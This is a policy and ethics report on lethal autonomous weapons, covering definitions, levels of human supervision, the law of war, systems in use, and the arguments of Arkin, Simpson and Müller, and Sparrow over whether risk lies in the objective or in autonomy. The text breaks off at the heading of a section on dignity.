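# Autonomy or the Objective: Where the Risk in Lethal Autonomous Weapons Lies

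## What lethal autonomous systems are and what decides how they behave

A lethal autonomous system, often called simply an autonomous weapon, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once a person has activated it. Some are decades old, such as landmines and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Newer ones use cameras and software to look for vehicles on a battlefield. Since 2013 governments have debated what limits to put on them, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately.

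Much of the debate is about where the danger comes from. One camp holds that it depends entirely on what people build, train and order the weapon to do, so a machine with good enough instructions could be better than a soldier. Another holds that the core problem is letting a machine decide to kill, however good its instructions. A third argues that no one can judge the instructions and the human role separately.

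### The critical functions

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do on their own. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat this definition as standard among states, campaigners and scholars.

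The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition and also explains how the weapons work. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and a reading that matches a general "target profile" triggers the strike. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, when or where.

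A weapon's critical functions are selecting a target and applying force to it. A weapon can fly, navigate or report by itself without counting as autonomous, and the ICRC also excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has already picked. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016) uses a broader scope that includes battlefield intelligence, the search for and analysis of data that guides later decisions.

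Diplomats have disagreed over whether the definition of these weapons should include the word "identify". In September 2025 the Geneva draft referred to weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the controversy. The chair then restored the word, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, and tried to address the concern that an extra condition would exclude some weapons from the definition. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, therefore states that a weapon still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

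The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its working definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Lundgren and Wood think this is far too broad, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. Before the adoption, the chair stated on record that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on its capability rather than its designers' purpose, according to another United Nations transcript.

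A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that waits over an area and dives when it finds a target. For example, an officer launches one with orders to attack self-propelled guns (artillery pieces that move on their own tracks or wheels) inside a 10 km by 10 km box for two hours. The officer has chosen the class of target, the place and the time, but the munition selects the particular gun. On the chair's reading, this is an autonomous weapon, because restricting a system to a class of targets does not exclude it from the definition when the system picks the target from that class. The chair's remarks imply that the answer could be different if scouts had located one particular battery and the officer had sent the munition against that battery alone.

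### What "autonomy" can mean

People use the word in at least four senses, and a good deal of the disagreement about these weapons comes from sliding between them.

In this debate, "autonomy" most often means freedom from supervision. *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) divides human influence over a weapon into direction (specifying beforehand what it should do), monitoring (watching it) and control (intervening in real time). A weapon is autonomous to the degree that it operates without these forms of influence.

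Engineers often use "autonomy" to mean the complexity of the task a machine can handle instead. On that scale, an "automatic" machine follows a fixed procedure, an "automated" one handles some variation, and an "autonomous" one handles an uncertain environment. Boulanin reports that experts dispute the boundaries and that the categories are hard to apply in practice.

A stricter sense of "autonomous" requires that a system be able to choose how to pursue its goal. The British defence ministry once reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood point out that this narrow definition let the ministry say it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

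Finally, philosophers tend to use "autonomy" to mean something like the capacity to set one's own goals and answer for them. Lundgren and Wood hold that no machine has this capacity, because machines execute processes and only people make choices in the morally relevant sense.

Weapons can be autonomous in different senses. A landmine is wholly unsupervised but performs a very simple task. A drone that plots its own route around air defences, then waits for a person to name the target, performs a complex task and chooses its means, yet has no autonomy in the critical functions. An argument against machines with goals of their own therefore does not apply to the loitering munition, which pursues the officer's goal. Similarly, a long record with simple missile-defence guns is weak evidence about software that has learned to recognise vehicles from examples. In *Secret Agent Man*, published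 in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus goes further and calls the word "autonomy" a distraction. He argues that a crude control loop that ignores its surroundings can do as much damage as an inscrutable algorithm, and that commanders need to know how much authority they can safely delegate to a given program for a given task.

The definition by critical functions avoids this complaint, though the complaint is fair about looser usage. The definition covers one delegated task, choosing and striking targets, however intelligent the machine is.

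### In, on and out of the loop

Boulanin sets out the standard shorthand for three levels of human supervision. With a human "in the loop", the munition finds a vehicle, sends back a picture and circles until an operator approves the attack. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person still makes the decision. With a human "on the loop", the munition attacks unless the operator stops it, perhaps within a few seconds. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can stop it, because the enemy has jammed the radio link or the designers never fitted one. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the last two kinds.

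A single weapon can move between these settings in flight. Jamming may turn a supervised munition into an unsupervised one halfway through its two hours, and what it does then depends on what somebody chose beforehand. Scherer notes that American Predator and Reaper drones circle or fly home when the link fails. A designer could just as easily make the loitering munition continue its mission.

The labels also describe the human role only at the moment of attack. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) distinguish control from judgement. Many people take control to mean direct operation of the weapon, while judgement extends from the design of the system to the decision on when and under what conditions to use force. States agree that human judgement is essential,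 but when they debate "meaningful human control" they disagree about how much of it an attack must retain.

### From political aim to engagement

A strike by the loitering munition is the last link in a chain, and people shape most of it.

1. **Political aim.** A government resolves to stop the shelling of a town.
2. **Rules of engagement.** The military issues its own orders on when, where and how its forces may use force, often narrower than the law allows. Here they forbid strikes close to hospitals.
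3. **Mission order.** A commander orders the destruction of the enemy's self-propelled guns east of the town that afternoon.
4. **Target description and limits.** An officer picks "self-propelled gun" from the munition's stored profiles, draws the box, marks the hospitals as no-strike zones and sets the two-hour clock.
5. **Trained policy or fixed program.** Software turns what the munition senses into what it does. In a fixed program, engineers have written the rules by hand, for instance a threshold of similarity above which the munition dives. A trained policy is a mapping from sensor input to action that a learning algorithm has fitted to examples or to a numerical score, the reward function.
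6. **Sensor reading.** The camera records a tracked vehicle with a long barrel, at a distance, through haze.
7. **Engagement.** The munition dives and detonates.

Objective specification is everything that defines what the system should achieve and avoid. It includes the mission order and, most visibly, the target description and limits, but training data or a reward function may have fixed much of it in the software years before the war. The officer planning the strike controls only the part that is set last. The political aim and the rules of engagement constrain the munition only so far as someone has translated them into terms its software can apply, so a rule against strikes near hospitals has no effect if nobody has entered the hospitals' locations.

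Until launch, people can correct the order, shrink the search area, or use a different weapon. After launch, they can intervene only if the designers provided a communications link, the link works, and someone is watching.

Perception can fail even when the objective is right and a supervisor is attentive. According to the ICRC, the target profile must match the legal definition of a military target, the sensor must detect the relevant signs accurately, the software or fuse must respond correctly, and the strike must land where it is aimed. Weather, darkness, decoys and electronic deception all interfere. An operator who sees the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

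Even a small error rate can produce many false matches in a large box. Suppose, with invented figures, that the box holds 6 guns and 300 civilian vehicles, and that the software recognises 95 per cent of the guns and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for guns. In one pass over all of them, it makes on average 5.7 correct matches and 3 false ones, so about a third of its matches are wrong. Halving the number of civilian vehicles would cut that share to about a fifth without any change to the software.

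It is not always clear whether a failure comes from faulty perception or a faulty objective. If the training images contained no combine harvesters and the munition hits one, the operator sees a misidentified target, but the engineer may see an incomplete specification.

### The law that applies to the attack

Three principles of the law of war (lawyers say international humanitarian law) govern any attack, whatever the weapon.

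Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. These conditions make some targets far easier for a machine than others. A tank, a military radar or a warship is military by nature and will very probably still be a military objective two hours later. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such targets with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service before the strike. For this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

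Self-propelled guns belong in that easier class, so the running example is fairly favourable to autonomy. But the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or disabled by wounds, and a gun's crew may be either when the munition arrives.

Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A gun in an open field and an identical gun in the courtyard of a crowded apartment block match the same target profile, but only the first may be a lawful target at that moment. The military advantage also changes, because destroying a gun is worth more while it is shelling a town than after its army has begun to withdraw.

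Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing suitable weapons, giving warnings where circumstances allow, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law expressly places some of these duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge at that moment whether every strike it might make would be lawful. For the loitering munition, the officer would have to consider anything that could trigger a strike within 100 square kilometres over two hours, including reasonably foreseeable changes. States have not settled whether to accept this reading, and they disagree even about whether such an attack begins when the weapon is activated or only when a target triggers the strike.

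### Systems in use in 2026

Sources disagree about how common these weapons are. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them as not yet in widespread development, while the ICRC says militaries already use them. This is partly because they define the weapons differently. The primer covers systems that use sensor suites and algorithms to identify targets independently, while the ICRC also counts mines and other simple devices.

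The best-documented cases are defensive. Close-in weapon systems, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles by themselves. Active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy, do the same against rockets fired at a tank. The ICRC describes systems of both types in which the user supervises and can cancel or suspend an attack, so they normally operate with a human on the loop.

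Some loitering munitions go further. Israel's Harpy waits over an area and dives on radar transmitters. It recognises them by their signals, and no operator approves the specific target. It is the closest match to the running example, although a parked gun emits no such signal. There is evidence that Turkey's Kargu-2 has a similar capability, but only weak evidence of its use. A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that such munitions were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not document a specific strike in which the machine had selected its own target.

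The Reaper is not an autonomous weapon, though many people picture it when they hear "killer robot". According to Scherer, it may steer itself in quiet phases of flight but does not select targets or launch missiles without direct human input. The ICRC's definition also excludes drones that steer themselves through the final seconds after a pilot points them at a vehicle.

The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against objects, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always under real-time supervision. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with more types of target, more offensive munitions, and growing interest in swarms. The good record of tightly confined systems is therefore weak evidence of how a munition will perform when it searches a large area with civilian traffic.

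### Comparing the objective with autonomy

Scherer's distinction between direction and supervision suggests a way to contrast the rival positions. Direction concerns the objective, while supervision concerns who, if anyone, approves the attack. Each can vary while the other stays fixed, at least in theory, and Scherer observes that strong direction can reduce the need for supervision, and vice versa.

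In this report, an objective is good if a weapon that carried it out exactly would make only lawful attacks for a lawful aim. An objective may be bad because someone intends unlawful harm or has described the target carelessly.

| | A person approves each attack | The munition attacks without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Good objective:** enemy self-propelled guns, with civilians out of harm's way | The operator can refuse a vehicle that the software has misread | A match triggers the dive, and nobody corrects a misreading |
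| **Bad objective:** any heavy vehicle in the box | The operator can spare the lorries and buses, if able to recognise them and willing to | The munition strikes guns, lorries and buses alike |

The "main locus of risk" is whichever factor changes expected wrongful harm more, the system's objective or the human's role. Let H be the expected wrongful harm for a given combination of the two. The effect of the objective is H(bad) minus H(good) with the human role held fixed, and the effect of autonomy is H(autonomous) minus H(approved) with the objective held fixed.

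The effect of each factor may depend on the other. With hypothetical values of 2 and 3 in the top row and 30 and 60 in the bottom row, repairing the objective prevents 28 units of harm where a person approves each attack and 57 where nobody does, so the objective matters more in both columns. But restoring human approval prevents only 1 unit under the good objective and 30 under the bad one, so we can't tell how much harm approval prevents without knowing how good the objective is. People who refuse to choose between autonomy and the objective as the source of risk base their position on this kind of dependence.

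The choice of examples can also bias the comparison. The objective looks decisive when a murderous order is compared with a small loss of supervision, but autonomy looks decisive when a trivial flaw in a target description is compared with the total loss of human control. A fair test must compare changes of a realistic size and estimate how often each occurs. It must also count all the attacks, since a military that no longer needs an operator for every munition may launch many more attacks.

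Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on how much harm the weapons cause. A person may believe that a machine wrongs the person it kills even if a soldier would have lawfully killed the same combatant at the same moment. The harm is the same in both cases, but the objection remains. The ICRC likewise holds that states must address ethical concerns in addition to legal requirements. Casualty figures could not confirm or refute such an objection, which has to be argued on moral grounds.

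## The case that the objective matters more than autonomy

Frightened, exhausted or grieving soldiers sometimes kill people they should have spared. Defenders of autonomous weapons usually start by arguing that a machine with lawful instructions might do so less often. If they are right, people should worry mainly about the instructions.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The best-known version of this case comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects wars to continue and robots to fight in them, and asks whether the robots could obey the law of war at least as well as people do. Part of his answer is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching driver is a bomber may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot's designers can make it hold fire until the identification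 is firmer, because its commander can accept losing it.

The other main part of Arkin's argument concerns emotion. The explanations he collects for war crimes include revenge for lost comrades, frustration, contempt for the enemy and pleasure in the power of killing. Nobody has to build any of these into a machine. A machine also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which Arkin cites as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects machines to have better sensors, combine information faster, and report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

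Arkin judges autonomous weapons against the conduct of human soldiers. He is convinced that machines can "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not expect a machine to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield". A weapon that kills some civilians would therefore meet this standard if soldiers in the same circumstances would have killed more. To achieve this, he proposes an ethical governor, software that blocks any lethal action that would break encoded law or rules of engagement.

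Some of this supports unmanned weapons in general rather than autonomous ones. An operator who approves a loitering munition's strikes from a distant base is in no danger either, and so has no reason to shoot first. Arkin partly answers this by pointing to reports of abuses with Predator and Reaper drones, which operators controlled directly. He also warns that distance encourages a "numbed killing" in which the operator feels no regret. But to show that software would do better, Arkin would need evidence about remote operators, and his main figures come from troops on the ground.

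### What the Iraq surveys found

In 2006 a US Army team surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq about their mental health and, for the first time, about battlefield ethics. Arkin quotes a dozen of the survey's findings. The table gives four of the results, with the exact figures on torture from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

| Answer in the 2006 survey | Soldiers | Marines |
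|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants. This meant stealing from them, damaging their property needlessly, or hitting or kicking them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). At the press briefing, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. That may be a fair comment on the torture question, but it does not fit the one in ten who reported mistreating someone.

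The surveys also support Arkin's explanation of why soldiers misbehave. Angry troops were about twice as likely to report unethical behaviour, and those who had lost a team member reported more violations. In the 2007 follow-up, the Mental Health Advisory Team estimated that 19.1 per cent of soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress had damaged property needlessly, against 9.9 per cent of the others. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), a study of one brigade, found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder was not a significant predictor after adjusting for combat.

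The numbers are rough, however. The Mental Health Advisory Team warns that nobody had validated the ethics questions, and that local medical staff and commanders chose the respondents. Most came from front-line companies, so they did not represent the roughly 138,000 soldiers then in Iraq. The team used almost the same sampling design in both years, so the warning applies to Arkin's figures too. Published versions of the 2006 results also differ. Arkin's figure implies that 55 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Warner and colleagues give 44 per cent.

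A bigger limitation for a comparison with weapons is that the team asked mainly about lesser misconduct: insults, property damage, hitting or kicking, and bending or ignoring the rules of engagement. It mentioned unlawful killing only as something a soldier might report. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that stress makes soldiers behave worse, but they don't give a rate of wrongful deaths to compare with a machine's. Many weapons would also replace people in different roles from the soldiers surveyed. The loitering munition would replace a gun crew or a pilot, whose mistakes may come more from poor information than from anger.

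### Robillard: "no killer robots, just us"

Arkin treats the machine as a better soldier. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, the philosopher Michael Robillard (2017) argues that comparing the machine to a soldier is confused, but like Arkin he concludes that autonomy is not the problem. He is responding mainly to the claim that these weapons create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing.

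Robillard's argument is a dilemma about whether the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense. By this he means something that can guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests.

Every decision by the munition can be traced to some agent, whether people or the munition itself. If the munition is not an agent, its "choice" of a gun is the output of procedures that people wrote, trained, bought and switched on. Each of those people is responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the munition is an agent, it is itself responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and its makers could seriously wrong it by reprogramming it or sending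 it to fight their wars.

Robillard thinks the first account is more likely. He compares the weapon to a social institution, and says it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by an office building full of workers. He also thinks that talk of killer robots is harmful, because designers and commanders who see the machine as responsible for the killing have less reason to examine their own part in it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the journal article on which he based the post, also responds to the argument that nobody can codify moral reasoning and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

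A commenter on Robillard's post accepted that there may be no responsibility gap in principle but saw one in practice. When a weapon learns from data and then fires without human approval, many people each contribute a little to the strike, so investigators may never work out who should have known what.

Even if Robillard is right about who is answerable, his argument doesn't establish how dangerous the weapon is. Removing the operator is also a human decision, so if the munition hits a bus that an operator would have spared, Robillard can say that the culpable act was sending it out unsupervised. His view is therefore compatible with strict limits on autonomy, if those limits are justified by foreseeable harm.

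### Simpson and Müller's fair tolerance

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, ask how often a lethal autonomous weapon can acceptably go wrong, and treat this as an engineering question. A society decides how reliable a bridge must be by weighing its cost and usefulness against the harm of a collapse and who would suffer it. They call this required reliability the tolerance level, and no bridge's is set so high that it must withstand every conceivable flood. If a bridge falls in conditions it should have withstood, an engineer, an inspector or a user is to blame, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years.

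For some products, a single failure does not show whether they meet the standard. Suppose regulators accept that an antimalarial drug may cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000. They would need records of many patients to tell whether the drug exceeds that rate, since one hallucinating patient is consistent with it. Autonomous weapons seem similar. A munition hitting a bus is terrible, but that strike alone does not show whether the weapon's error rate is too high.

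Under this scheme, public authorities must set the tolerance level and license the weapon, engineers must build the weapon to meet that level, and commanders must use it only in the conditions for which the level was set. Whoever fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, there may still be some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this, and give the hypothetical example of a weapon that attacks one noncombatant for every 100 combatants.

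The obvious difficulty is that people who cross a bridge choose to and benefit from it, whereas civilians under the munition did not ask for it. Unlike Arkin, as they read him, Simpson and Müller do not think saving lives overall is enough, so they take this difficulty seriously. Their example builds on one by the philosopher James Lenman. It starts with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die.

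| Policy | Risk after the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe for the sake of the rest, and those people could reasonably object. Policy G is also unequal, but it lowers everyone's risk. Simpson and Müller argue that a good autonomous weapon resembles G. It takes the attacker's soldiers off the battlefield, and the civilians on the other side, though still at risk, are safer than when soldiers did the fighting.

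Their test has two conditions. Let r1 be the risk of unjust death that civilians face from an all-human force, and r2 the risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. The weapons are permissible only if r2 is less than r1 and as low as technology allows. Both risks cover all of a force's operations. A munition half as dangerous per strike as the artillery it replaces would still fail if the army made three times as many strikes because the munition was cheap, since the total risk would be one and a half times as large.

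The second condition makes the test stricter than Arkin's and makes autonomy relevant again. If an operator with a working radio link could catch some of the munition's mistakes, then r2 is not yet as low as it could be, and the condition seems to require the operator. Simpson and Müller do not draw this conclusion, but it seems hard to avoid except where links fail or people are too slow to help.

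They think some weapons will pass, most easily those used in air-to-air combat, underwater warfare, space and nearly uninhabited land. They also expected that within about a decade software would be able to tell armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles by their distinctive heat and shape. This is close to what the loitering munition has to do. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, adds that a commander can make the proportionality judgement in advance by choosing the area, for instance a stretch of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy. He expects machines to struggle for some time to tell individual combatants from civilians. *Robots and Respect* defends the intuition that autonomous targeting is ethically problematic, but grants that the case for using it in restricted domains is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged.

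Simpson and Müller's conclusion is narrower than their slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", suggests. They defend two necessary conditions but leave open whether such weapons would make governments too ready to go to war or give their owners too much power.

### Bogosian on bad procedures and bad wars

Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, addresses those wider worries in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Bogosian wrote it after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations in August 2017 for a ban. Bogosian disclosed having just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army.

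The essay starts with how armies already kill. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew carries out the request. Nobody deliberates about the morality of each death. Soldiers memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls an algorithm. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and an engineer with bad procedures could take the blame in the same way. So if killing by machine is wrong because it lacks moral deliberation, much ordinary soldiering is wrong too.

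This usefully corrects the picture of a soldier weighing each shot, but the parallel is not exact. In Bogosian's example, a person checks the particular coordinates before the guns fire, but the loitering munition selects its coordinates after the last human check.

On the consequences of autonomous weapons, Bogosian repeatedly argues that the feared harm would also follow from technology that few people want to ban. If governments are more willing to go to war when fewer of their soldiers would die, then remotely controlled vehicles have the same effect, and so, in principle, do body armour and medics. Hackers might redirect an autonomous weapon, but someone could also replace the GPS coordinates in an existing guided bomb. Bogosian concedes that machines react faster and could escalate a confrontation into a clash sooner, but points out that a government can pay compensation for a wrecked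 machine but not for a dead soldier.

Even if autonomous weapons led to more wars, total deaths might not rise. Bogosian assumes that half of those who die in war are civilians. If machines replaced every soldier and civilian deaths per war stayed the same, each war would kill half as many people, and the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. In Bogosian's own undergraduate model, total casualties rise only if governments regard the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. Bogosian thinks casualties could rise or fall, with worse effects in foreign interventions than in wars of national security.

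One commenter on the essay identified an exception, a harm that comes from autonomy whatever objective the attackers choose. Labour makes up most of the cost of killing someone with a bullet, and autonomous weapons reduce the labour needed. A remotely piloted drone keeps its pilot out of danger but still takes up the pilot's time. With autonomous weapons, a small group could attack far more people than it could if its members had to aim each weapon themselves.

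### The argument as premises

These writers differ on a good deal, but one can assemble their case as follows.

1. Lawful conduct and the risk to people who are not legitimate targets settle whether an attack is acceptable. Human approval matters only as a means to these.
2. Human forces set the standard. A weapon is acceptable if it exposes civilians to less risk than they do, and to as little as technology allows.
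3. People can specify a lawful objective for the mission in terms that the weapon can apply.
4. Programming or training can give the weapon a policy that meets this specification in real combat, including when its sensors see poorly.
5. Testers can verify this before anyone uses the weapon.
6. Those who use it will give it lawful aims and keep it within the tested limits.
7. Such a weapon is therefore acceptable without a person's approval of each attack, and the main danger lies in a bad objective.

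Premises 1 and 2 are moral, and anyone who believes that a machine wrongs whomever it kills will reject premise 1. Premises 3 to 6 are empirical. Müller sees no reason in principle why these weapons could not comply with the law of war, and he likewise calls whether they will "an empirical question". Someone can accept both moral premises and still oppose every autonomous weapon now available because testers cannot yet verify how it will behave.

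The conclusion that the objective matters *more* also requires that, once the objective is good, removing the operator adds little harm compared with the harm a bad objective would do. Arkin goes further and expects removing people to reduce harm.

### Comparing an ideal machine with a real soldier

Critics object that this case compares soldiers at their worst with a machine that does not exist. Arkin's own paper supports this objection by listing several "daunting problems" as unsolved, including turning the law into a form that machines can use, guaranteeing that behaviour stays within ethical limits, and telling combatants from noncombatants. These correspond roughly to premises 3 to 5. A machine could be free of anger and still make mistakes that no soldier would, such as diving at a combine harvester.

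Soldiers can improve as well. In Iraq in 2007–08, Warner and colleagues tested a training programme in which officers used clips from films such as *Platoon* to lead 60- to 90-minute discussions of ethical dilemmas. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the brigade's sampled soldiers reported needless damage to property; about three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison and relied on soldiers' own reports, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that Arkin was too pessimistic in claiming that one cannot realistically expect normal people to obey the law of war in combat. A fair comparison would be between the machine and well-trained soldiers.

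Defenders can reply that their standard already requires comparing real machines with real soldiers. Simpson and Müller call whether r2 is below r1 a "deep and difficult question" rather than assuming the answer. They would forbid any weapon that fails the test, and they want governments to license weapons only after thorough testing and inspection. Critics who demand perfection make the opposite mistake by comparing a real machine with an ideal soldier.

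The reply is logically sound, but it makes the case depend on a condition that is hard to meet. If a munition passes 3,000 civilian vehicles in independent, realistic trials and attacks none, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only in circumstances like those of the trials. At exactly that rate, a search area with 300 civilian vehicles would still produce about one wrong match in every three passes. Testers would also need a comparable figure for the gun crews or pilots the munition would replace, and the Iraq surveys do not provide one.

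## The case that autonomy itself is the problem

Suppose testing showed that the loitering munition made no mistakes. Given a lawful objective, it would attack only what the law allows and break off whenever a good officer would. Many critics would drop their objections, because they were worried about mistakes. Others would still object, because they think a machine should never decide to kill.

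Objections that would still apply under a perfect policy mostly appeal to duties and rights, whatever the outcome. Philosophers call such arguments deontological, and arguments from good and bad outcomes consequentialist. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) sort the arguments for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons this way in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*. They support a ban, but concede that outcomes alone make a poor case for banning every such weapon, since some pose no significant threat to overall human welfare. The case for a complete ban therefore needs an argument from duties or rights.

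### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known argument of this sort is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, run by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no malfunction or mix-up in the orders. The machine understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or the value of frightening other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

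His argument runs as follows.

1. **Someone must be responsible.** A war is just only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least respect that people owe an enemy. He adds that without it nobody could prosecute war crimes, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight.
2. **The programmers are not, unless they were negligent.** They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
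3. **The commander is not.** An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose where to land. The more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to punish the officer.
4. **The machine is not.** To hold something responsible, people must be able to punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that others could pity. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.
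5. **Nobody is left**, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. Children have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them, but not enough to answer for what they do. He expects sophisticated weapons to have this intermediate level of autonomy for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the commander responsible, but would then risk punishing officers for acts they could not control.

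The argument depends on a machine far more capable than the loitering munition. Sparrow says that a weapon autonomous only in the "fire and forget" sense raises no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The munition pursues the officer's goal, so it gives little support to step 3.

The gap also probably does not survive a perfect policy. Formally it does, because step 1 covers every death, including lawful ones. But steps 2 and 3 are persuasive when the machine does something its makers and its commander did not want. If the weapon does only what the commander lawfully ordered, it is hard to see why the commander cannot answer for the deaths.

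### Whether the commander can answer for the weapon

Simpson and Müller think the commander can be held responsible even for unlawful deaths, and they argue this using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. They accept that a responsibility gap can exist in civilian life, when a child kills someone and the parents could not have foreseen it. But when child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, kill people, they think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, is clearly responsible, along with the adults who helped him arm the children. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, like letting a learner driver take the car out alone. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it may do something unexpected is negligent in the same way.

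This is a convincing answer to the case of the surrendering soldiers, at least if the officer had some warning of how the machine might behave. It works less well for a weapon that passed every reasonable test and then killed in a way nobody could have expected. For such cases, Simpson and Müller separate responsibility from blame. In their malaria drug example, the company is responsible for the hallucinations and may owe compensation, though it has done nothing blameworthy. An army could likewise owe compensation to the families of civilians killed by such a weapon. Sparrow, however, thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were. Even if they can sue the army for compensation, they still won't have a reason for this particular death.

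Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, goes further than Simpson and Müller by arguing that existing moral ideas about war are enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Oimann and Tollon (2024) suspect that the two sides often talk past each other because they have not said what they take responsibility to be. One view is that a person either is or isn't responsible, and blame is fair only if it matches that fact. A rule that commanders answer for everything could then be unjust, as Sparrow fears. The other view is that the practice of holding people to account determines who is responsible, in which case an army might close the responsibility gap by adopting the rule and telling its officers in advance.

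Putting a person in the loop might not close the responsibility gap. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the computer was wrong, it is again uncertain who is to blame, even though the pilot pulled the trigger. So the gap, if there is one, comes from relying on software's judgement, and weapons with autonomy in the critical functions are the most obvious case.

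### Dignity

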